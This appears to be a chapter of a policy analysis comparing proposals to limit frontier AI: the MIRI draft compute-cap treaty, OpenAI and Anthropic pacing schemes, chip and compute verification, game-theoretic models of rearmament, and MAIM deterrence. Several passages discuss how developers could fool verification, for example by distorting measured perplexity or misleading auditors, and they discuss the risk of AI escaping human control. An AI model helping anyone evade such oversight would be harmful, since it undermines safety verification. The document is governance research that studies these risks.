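A month later, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out what such a prohibition could look like in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods. The draft agreement relies on a weaker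 claim, that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and form its first Executive Council, and nearly all other states would eventually join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might gain a couple of years.

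The central rule limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, a Chinese and an American model that anyone could already download in 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Companies could not have trained either model under the agreement, but people could keep using both.

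Inspectors would check compliance by tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need. Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips through purchase records, power consumption, surprise inspections and whistle-blowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site; that many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

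An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve half of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen chips would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster is therefore nearly useless for forbidden training, as long as the forbidden models need that much compute.

But they will need less computing power as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, what takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and someone could do it on sixteen unmonitored chips in a fortnight. The draft would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues regret this, but think that only thousands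 or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence and whistle-blowers. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has not fallen nearly as fast as the compute needed for AI, so nuclear inspectors have never had this problem to the same degree.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. They might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

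Those who propose the agreement concede that it would give up useful AI, end the American lead and expose sensitive information to inspectors. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building and working up to the full agreement, much as Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn hoped to reach a world without nuclear weapons in stages. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, advises against smaller first steps because it considers the situation already out of hand. Global Zero's supporters, by contrast, mostly thought early steps were worth taking even if abolition never followed.

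### The nuclear precedents they chose

People who write about restraint on AI often make nuclear comparisons. In 2023, OpenAI's founders likened superintelligence to nuclear power and wanted to leave less capable AI free of licences and audits, according to AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power*. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The annotated draft notes that governments leave nuclear technical details to the IAEA and keep them out of the NPT, but it includes its own best guesses in the treaty text for clarity. Scher and colleagues cite past restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and cases in which countries intervened to stop violations of arms control agreements.

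These are mostly precedents for stopping the spread of a weapon rather than abolishing it. Relying on them is sensible, since the NPT has worked for decades and nobody has ever tried abolition. But when a small state breaks the NPT, the nuclear powers are strong enough to put pressure on it. The MIRI draft would bind the United States and China, and no stronger state could pressure them to comply. In that respect it is much closer to nuclear zero than to the treaty it borrows from. Abecassis offers a precedent from outside arms control, comparing the agreement to defensive alliances that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. The comparison holds only if both governments see superintelligence, rather than each other, as the threat.

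### Limits that would rise

The proposals of late 2026 would require much less. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

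They also do not want to stop. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes the same post as calling it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI's plan lets progress continue unless a delay is justified, whereas the MIRI draft keeps a prohibition in place until lifting it is justified. If safeguards kept pace with progress, the limits in OpenAI's plan might never delay anyone.

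Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published his own plan the same day. His essay that September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), had proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turned these proposals into principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. He called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wanted to keep American export controls on China while negotiating with it.

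Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If every round of improvement had to include such a wait, a company could complete at most 26 rounds a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait, however fast its models worked. The rule would not limit how much the company gained in each round.

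*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a stricter version of the same idea. Its treaty would require audits of any model above a compute threshold and let an international network of safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable, so governments could turn the treaty into a freeze without negotiating again.

### What governments have proposed

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a "Manchester Compact" that Britain hopes to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security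 Institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The G20 is a good forum for the plan because it includes both the United States and China, but the plan sets no limit on how capable a model may be.

Two months earlier, the American government had chosen to let AI companies regulate themselves. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as voluntary, with commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."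 Commitments like these govern how companies supervise their work, so a company could honour all of them and still build superintelligence as fast as it could.

The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their strategic missiles.

### What should a limit count?

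Arms control treaties count objects such as missiles and warheads. Altman and Brockman would measure AI by perplexity. Their chief scientist had proposed this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that companies could use it to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models score lower. Let p be the probability the model gives to the word that actually comes next. The model's loss is the average of −ln p over all the words, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words each time. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

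Perplexity is a better measure than compute in that it also reflects better methods. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes someone at the evaluator METR who thought it much better than compute alone for this reason. A fixed compute cap permits more capable models every year as methods improve, which is why Scher and colleagues had to add a ban on research.

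But perplexity leaves out whatever a model learns after pretraining. Much of that comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures in response, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Kaplan expected a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to give them time to find better training methods.

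In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress such a cap would miss. Among models that anyone can download, ability at a given perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as ability at the frontier, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov thought far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably do less, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move their effort elsewhere. After the superpowers froze their numbers of missile launchers in 1972, they similarly went on adding warheads to each missile.

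Companies could also cheat on the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A company could cheat less noticeably by taking a model with a perplexity of 4 and making it give one word in every hundred a probability of one in ten billion. The model's measured perplexity would rise to about 5, although it would lose very little ability. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might have to retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

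Larsen and colleagues still favoured a perplexity cap, because even a flawed standard would slow companies down and could be improved later. They also wanted to limit progress in training methods. Otherwise, companies would accumulate discoveries they could not use, and anyone who stole them or broke the agreement could advance very quickly. Although Larsen and colleagues started from a much milder position, this limit is close to the MIRI draft's restrictions on research.

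### From a ceiling to a rollback

The proposals differ most in how they would treat existing systems. A ceiling would forbid only systems well beyond today's, a freeze would hold new systems to about the present level, and a rollback would remove models or equipment already in use.

| Proposal | Who would have to join | Place on the scale | What would loosen it | Nearest nuclear arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
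| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | No ceiling | Nothing to loosen | Hotlines and exchanges of information |
| Amodei's speed limit | American companies first | Slower progress, no ceiling | The end of each waiting period | Arms limitation |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Leading AI companies | A ceiling that rises, height not yet set | Evidence of adequate safeguards | Arms limitation |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Everyone | A fixed ceiling above present systems | Scientific consensus and public support | Zero, for a weapon nobody has built |
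| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, then nearly all states | A freeze | Progress on alignment, misuse and oversight | Zero for superintelligence, an end to production for present AI |
| The same draft, with existing chips removed | The same | A rollback | The same | Zero |

Only the last three amount to deep mutual restraint, and none of the six closely matches Glaser's small arsenals. The MIRI draft is the closest, because every country would keep its existing models. Glaser wanted each power to keep a few dozen warheads so that it could retaliate against a cheater, but Scher and colleagues don't propose using the remaining models that way. They rely on inspection, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the violator's project.

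Scher and colleagues considered the rollback in the table's last row because it would leave more time to respond to a violation. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The researchers chose the milder version so that people could keep the benefits of today's AI.

The draft's focus on training may already be out of date. It was chosen in the hope of stopping before anyone had a model that could do much of the work of AI research. Once such a model exists, the draft says, governments must control how people use it as well as what they train. In September 2026 Amodei described AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason that progress had sped up since the summer. By the draft's reasoning, a freeze signed now would have to restrict some models that companies already use every day, and it would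 become more of a rollback with each year of delay.

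## Would AI restraint fail through cheating or a race to resume?

Waltz expected governments to hide a few warheads, and Schelling expected them to race to rebuild in a crisis. Both predictions depend on the physical facts that the material for one bomb is small and keeps for decades, and that a single bomb can destroy a city. Governments that broke an agreement on AI would instead need thousands of chips, the files that make up a trained model, and the methods for training a better one. Inspectors could look for chips much as they look for uranium plants, but files and methods are information, which people can copy.

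### Chips and data centres

Schelling wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator. A training run of 10^26 operations needs far more room, because it would take about 25,000 H100 chips three months at the speed assumed earlier. The chips alone draw nearly 18 megawatts, and they need a building, a grid connection and cooling.

AI chips are also better accounted for than plutonium. Nearly all the chips that matter are at most a few years old, and only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start from recent sales records.

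A small error in counting chips would still matter. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of them, those 200,000 chips could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. But running them would take about 140 megawatts, which inspectors could look for. Waltz's claim that nobody could police a ban is therefore much weaker for AI than for warheads, as long as the forbidden models need large training runs.

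Inspectors would also have to know what a declared data centre is doing, since the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed that companies log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by whether they improve AI capabilities, and publish the shares after an independent auditor has checked them. In their example, a limit cuts the share of a company's compute spent on improving capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share spent on serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent.

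In the fuller version published under the same title, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. They thought additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies had strong reasons to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 per cent of all a company's compute, a company under a 15 per cent cap might really be using 21 per cent, but it would still have cut its research compute by two-thirds. A slowdown can still work with an error of that size, whereas sixteen undetected warheads could undo nuclear zero.

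The auditors need a rule for what counts as capabilities work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) would count doubtful cases against the company and treat work that needs little compute as negligible. Treating low-compute work as negligible is reasonable for a limit meant to slow companies down, but riskier for a halt lasting decades, because an idea that took little compute to develop could eventually make large training runs unnecessary.

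Secrecy is a harder problem. Anthropic gave the evaluator METR unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up research there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A warhead inspector can make do with a red or green light, but METR needed the details, and even then much of the evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to go further and place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, but admitting evaluators from a rival state would be much harder.

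AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a "Plan A" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Inspectors could then see everything without giving anyone an advantage, and rivals would know equally well how to build the next model. But anyone with enough unmonitored chips could use the published methods too.

### How long would a cap hold?

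A better training method may take only a few pages to describe, and it makes every existing chip more useful. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b,

where F is the number of operations used in training, k is the benefit of additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. By comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, they put k at about 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C constant while b rises by that much, ln F has to fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, roughly six, each year.

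At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. The table compares this with other rates. The last two columns use the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations and the 10^22 operations that sixteen H100s, the largest cluster it leaves unmonitored, could perform.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a three-month run by then | Fits under the 10^24 cap after | Within reach of sixteen H100s after |
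|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (low end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 10^26 | 25,000 | Never | Never |
| 2.4-fold (research at half the central speed) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,200 | 5.1 years | 10.3 years |
| Threefold (the estimate in the MIRI draft) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2,800 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 2.8 × 10^24 | 700 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Fiftyfold (high end) | 4 × 10^22 | 10 | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

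The range is wide because the estimate of k comes from only three families of models. But any rate near the middle would make a fixed cap ineffective within a few years, and the MIRI draft's halt could last for decades. To stop developers from matching today's 10^26 FLOP models under a 10^24 FLOP cap for twenty years, governments would have to hold efficiency gains to about 26 per cent a year. They could lower the cap every year instead, but if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall to 10^22 FLOP in about two and a half years. Below that, even the smallest unmonitored clusters would be large enough to exceed it.

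A cap on compute would still slow progress while it lasted. Ho and colleagues found that leading models' scores rose by 0.55 a year, and that better methods would have added about 0.3 without more compute. Holding compute constant would therefore have cut the pace by a little under half.

A cap on the size of training runs might also slow the discovery of better methods, because some of them work well only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that barely improves efficiency at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. Researchers working under a low cap would gain less from such techniques and might overlook them. Davidson thinks this effect is probably only a small obstacle to AI speeding up its own development, but he was not considering a cap,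 which would keep researchers from working at large scale at all.

A starting threshold of 10^26 FLOPs may already be too high to cover many capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports remarks by his colleague Sam McCandlish, who said that some of these models had advanced the frontier. He warned that laws with a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. If progress is sixfold a year, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about fifteen months of it.

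The news alarmed some people who favour agreements based on monitoring chips. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum user called it "really bad news" for most such agreements, and for Plan A in particular. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, and that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26. Nesov is right that a figure for most models does not settle the matter for the largest, but it does shorten the time available. If outsiders have overestimated the compute needed for a capability by a factor of four, it will come within reach of unmonitored chips about nine months sooner than they expect.

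Fetter and others hoped that years of clean inspections would build enough trust for governments to give up their last warheads. Under a compute cap, a clean record would reassure governments less each year, because a forbidden project would need fewer and fewer chips. Restrictions on research would have to prevent that decline, and inspectors are less able to check those restrictions than any other part of an agreement.

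### AI's mobilisation schedule

The first item on an AI version of Schelling's schedule for bombs would be models that already exist, because putting a stored model to work takes hours or days. In early December 2026, Anthropic had at least three unreleased models, dating from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A ban on new training would leave these models with Anthropic unless the agreement also covered stored weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

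Under a freeze, the chips in data centres would keep serving customers, and operators could switch them to training as soon as a government told them to. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about nine days on 250,000 H100s. Chips that had been idle would take somewhat longer to bring back into service. Schelling thought India might need a few weeks to rebuild a bomb, so a freeze could leave the AI powers closer to resuming training than former nuclear powers would be to rearming.

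They would also need staff. AI researchers leave a fuller record of their work than the makers of Fogbank did, and a stored model that can do research preserves some of the researchers' skill, but not their judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful.

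The reward for being the first to resume AI training would grow throughout a freeze if research on methods continued. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, two years of that research would let the same chips produce a model about 0.6 points more capable, a single jump equal to slightly more than a year of ordinary progress. A former nuclear power that rearmed after twenty years, by contrast, would build much the same bomb as before, or a worse one.

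### What is a three-month lead worth?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measured models by their time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time, and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months ahead can do tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). If the leader's model can do 27-hour tasks, the longest that public models can now do, its rival's can do tasks of about 15 hours. In the earlier illustration of a nuclear race, a three-month lead gave one side thirty weapons and the other none.

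Time horizons don't measure military power, and a modest lead might be decisive in some field, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's computer networks. But the leading AI companies have been only months apart for some time, and none has come close to a monopoly.

Rivals can also catch up by copying. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, called the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal models or algorithms, or train its own models on the outputs of American ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, concluded that an American slowdown would slow China too, because China would have less to copy. In a nuclear race, by contrast, one country's pause would do little to delay another's first bomb.

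Parrack thought the real American advantage was in compute, where the United States led by about nine to one. The leading American company may have only about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimated would make its research 1.9 times as fast. If both started level and capability kept pace with research, after a year the American company would be ahead by almost eleven months of research at the Chinese company's pace. By METR's measure, its models could then do tasks about eight times as long as the Chinese company's could. Parrack used the compute advantage to show that the United States had room to slow down. The same advantage should worry Beijing, because it would let the United States resume faster, and Glaser's first condition for safe disarmament, in the volume edited by May, was that both sides could rebuild at the same rate.

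### If AI does the research

A short lead would matter much more if each model helped to build the next one faster. Suppose the leader needs six months for its next generation of AI, three for the one after, then one and a half, and so on. Its rival follows the same path three months behind. At month nine, the leader has finished two generations and the rival one. At just over eleven months, the leader has finished four and the rival still only one. The gap in capability widens even though the rival stays three months behind.

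The process cannot continue like that indefinitely, because the leader would have built infinitely many generations by month twelve. If chips, experiments or a legal waiting period impose a minimum time for each generation, the gap stops growing. A three-month lead is worth about one generation with the 90-day wait that Amodei has discussed, and could be worth six with Anthropic's present 14-day wait. Rules like these would make races less dangerous in the way Glaser suggested, by making a head start turn into an advantage more slowly. Both sides would have to follow them, even in a crisis.

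Some of this feedback is probably happening already. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

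Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling in speed rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments makes extra research labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still hold research back later.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun that year, doubted that AI had caused the speed-up at all. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason by reinforcement learning, and nobody attributed that to AI doing the research. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, and it may have got the same benefit from the same technique a year later. This explanation fits the timing of both changes well, but not OpenAI's latest figures,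 in which Larsen and colleagues saw a remarkable acceleration over the past year in pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning. More chips or better data might account for that acceleration, so it doesn't prove that AI caused it.

A three-month lead is thus worth fairly little today, but it could be worth a great deal if AI takes over most of the research and compute doesn't become a bottleneck. A government deciding whether to trust an agreement would have to plan for that possibility without knowing how likely it is.

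### Illustration: the rearmament game with a ceiling, a freeze and a rollback

The game used for nuclear rearmament can also model AI restraint. As before, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 4 to each, and an open race is worth 2 to each. The other payoffs are invented to reflect how quickly each side could resume and how much a lead would matter.

| Agreement | Resume alone | Caught unprepared | Resume if the chance that the rival does exceeds |
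|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling well below the point where AI can improve itself | 3 | 1.5 | 67% |
| Ceiling just below that point | 5 | 0 | Always |
| Freeze in its first year | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| Freeze after years of research on methods | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| Rollback of chips and factories | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Rollback when each side suspects hidden stocks | 3 | 0 | 33% |

A low enough ceiling weakens both critics' warnings. Each side keeps strong AI, so a rival that slightly exceeds the limit gains little, and neither side has to build up from nothing. Both warnings become stronger as the ceiling approaches the point at which AI could take over its own development. A small violation might then bring a large and growing lead, and even a government that trusted its rival would be tempted to exceed the ceiling first.

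Schelling's warning applies to a freeze, and more so the longer it lasts, because the chips are still running, the staff are nearby, and new methods may be accumulating. Glaser's conditions are also hard to meet, since the two sides have unequal compute and could resume within days. Quick detection would be difficult too. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the speed of AI progress from test scores two to three months after it began, but their method raised false alarms in an average of 38 per cent of cases where nothing had changed. A secret project would not publish its scores, so inspectors would need to detect the training itself. Strict limits on research would keep the freeze closer to the table's third row than its fourth.

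A rollback would do the most to calm the race that Schelling feared, because rebuilding might take a decade or more, by Scher and colleagues' estimate. Advanced chip factories are large and take years to build, so other states would have time to respond or to punish the violator. But Glaser's warning about small numbers would apply more strongly. Ten thousand hidden chips hardly matter when the world has millions, but after a rollback they might be the only large cluster left. Inspectors might eventually account for most chips, but they could not confirm that every copy of a model's weights was gone, since a copy fits on a few disks.

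Supporters of AI restraint fear most that a country that builds a superintelligence might lose control of it. The nuclear game also leaves out this danger, since a country that rebuilds its bombs does not expect to lose control of them. Suppose that resuming, whether by one side or both, carries a chance r of a catastrophe worth 0 to everyone. In the basic game, resuming alone is then worth 3(1 − r) and an open race 2(1 − r). When r is zero, a government should resume only if it sees more than a 33 per cent chance that its rival will. That threshold rises to 42 per cent when r is 10 per cent, and to 71 per cent when r is 50 per cent.

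Fear of AI therefore makes an agreement more stable if both governments share it. If one puts the risk from AI at 50 per cent and the other dismisses it, the second will still resume once its suspicion of the first reaches 33 per cent. The first has to allow for that, however much it fears what either of them might build.

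## Do the arguments from deterrence, example and independence apply to AI?

In his debate with Sagan, Waltz called nuclear weapons the only weapons that "work decisively against their own use", and he credited them with the long peace. Nobody has a superintelligence yet, so a ceiling on AI would not remove something with a record of keeping the peace.

The West's decision to give up biological and chemical weapons is a better precedent for limiting AI than nuclear zero is. Tertrais wrote that Western countries gave them up because they could still count on nuclear weapons to deter others from using such weapons. Governments that limited AI would also keep their nuclear arsenals, along with whatever AI the agreement allowed.

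Waltz's reasoning may favour a ceiling on AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) review fears that very advanced AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would undermine the second-strike capability that Waltz thinks keeps the peace. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such systems, even superintelligent ones. But a government might still be quick to fire in a crisis if it merely feared that its arsenal was vulnerable.

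Advanced AI could also help to keep the peace. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might monitor arms control agreements, correct leaders' misjudgements and let governments make binding commitments. A ceiling might prevent some of these uses, but AI has no record comparable to the sixty-five years without a world war that Waltz could cite for nuclear weapons.

### Would a superintelligence deter its own use?

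Nuclear weapons deter their own use because the victim can retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Suppose that a first strike costs I to carry out and has a chance π of destroying the enemy's whole arsenal. If it succeeds, the attacker wins a prize V. If it fails, the enemy's retaliation does damage D. Striking pays only if V is greater than

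V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose a strike has a 90 per cent chance of success and the attacker loses nothing unless it fails. If failure would bring damage of 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 111 to justify striking. If the damage would be 10,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,111. More destructive weapons therefore make striking less attractive, and a government that waits survives.

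In the same paper's model of an AI race, waiting does not make a government safer. Its rival may still build a system that nobody can control, and if the rival succeeds, the government that waited has lost. The model also assumes that the winner dominates so completely that no one can retaliate. That is a strong assumption, since the loser would probably still have nuclear weapons, at least for a while.

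The nearest thing to retaliation in AI is loss of control, which *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls a "public cost" because it threatens the developer and its rival alike. A simplified version of the paper's model shows when this risk would deter a government from racing. Two equally capable states compete. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0, and a catastrophe −C. If both hold back, each has an even chance of a safe win later, worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, but racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the figure Roussel and colleagues use.

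| Situation | Hold back | Race | Racing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back | 0.5 | 0.85 − 0.15C | C is below 2.3 |
| The rival races, and only the first system to be finished is dangerous | −0.15C | 0.43 − 0.15C | Always |
| The rival races, and each project adds its own danger | −0.15C | 0.36 − 0.28C | C is below 2.8 |

If a catastrophe means extinction, most people would put C well above 2.8, so they would keep an agreement as long as their rival did. But if the rival is racing, even someone with a very high C should hold back only if a second project would add to the danger. The result also depends on the assumed risk. A government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent would race against a restrained rival unless C was at least about 50.

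Waltz thought that even a slight risk of enormous damage is enough to deter. Fear of losing control of AI has not deterred the people who build it. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies kept building it. One reason may be that each developer can believe its own safeguards will work, whereas anyone can count an enemy's missiles. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning, based on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. Anyone who really would rather die than be defeated has a negative C and therefore always races.

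Engineers might be able to build in a penalty for aggression. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers "automatic degradation", in which a first strike by the United States would cause some of its own key assets, such as AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure, to lock or decay. The United States could get around this by training new AI systems without the mechanism. The proposed answer is that getting caught doing so would also trigger the penalty, but this makes the scheme depend on inspectors again.

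### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is the best-known attempt to apply deterrence to AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, an AI entrepreneur. It proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which each great power watches the others' AI projects. If one made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by covertly corrupting training runs, then by open cyberattacks, and if necessary by bombing data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every government from making the attempt.

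The threat is plausible because AI development is easy to damage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point to data centres too large and hot to bury easily, lax security at most companies, and a fragile supply chain for chips. They want governments to keep their AI projects vulnerable by not protecting them too heavily. They also want governments to agree on a ladder of escalating responses and discuss which projects would provoke an attack. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help.

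MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two work in opposite ways. During the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first, because the other could always strike back. Under MAIM, each side must be able to strike first and succeed. Michael Mazarr, who proposed "virtual" nuclear arsenals in 1997, wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But China, unlike Iran, can threaten the United States with nuclear retaliation.

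Critics have focused on what would trigger an attack. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft agreement, tested the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, including a red line that rivals can monitor. He expected AI to take over research gradually, so that no single step would seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid.

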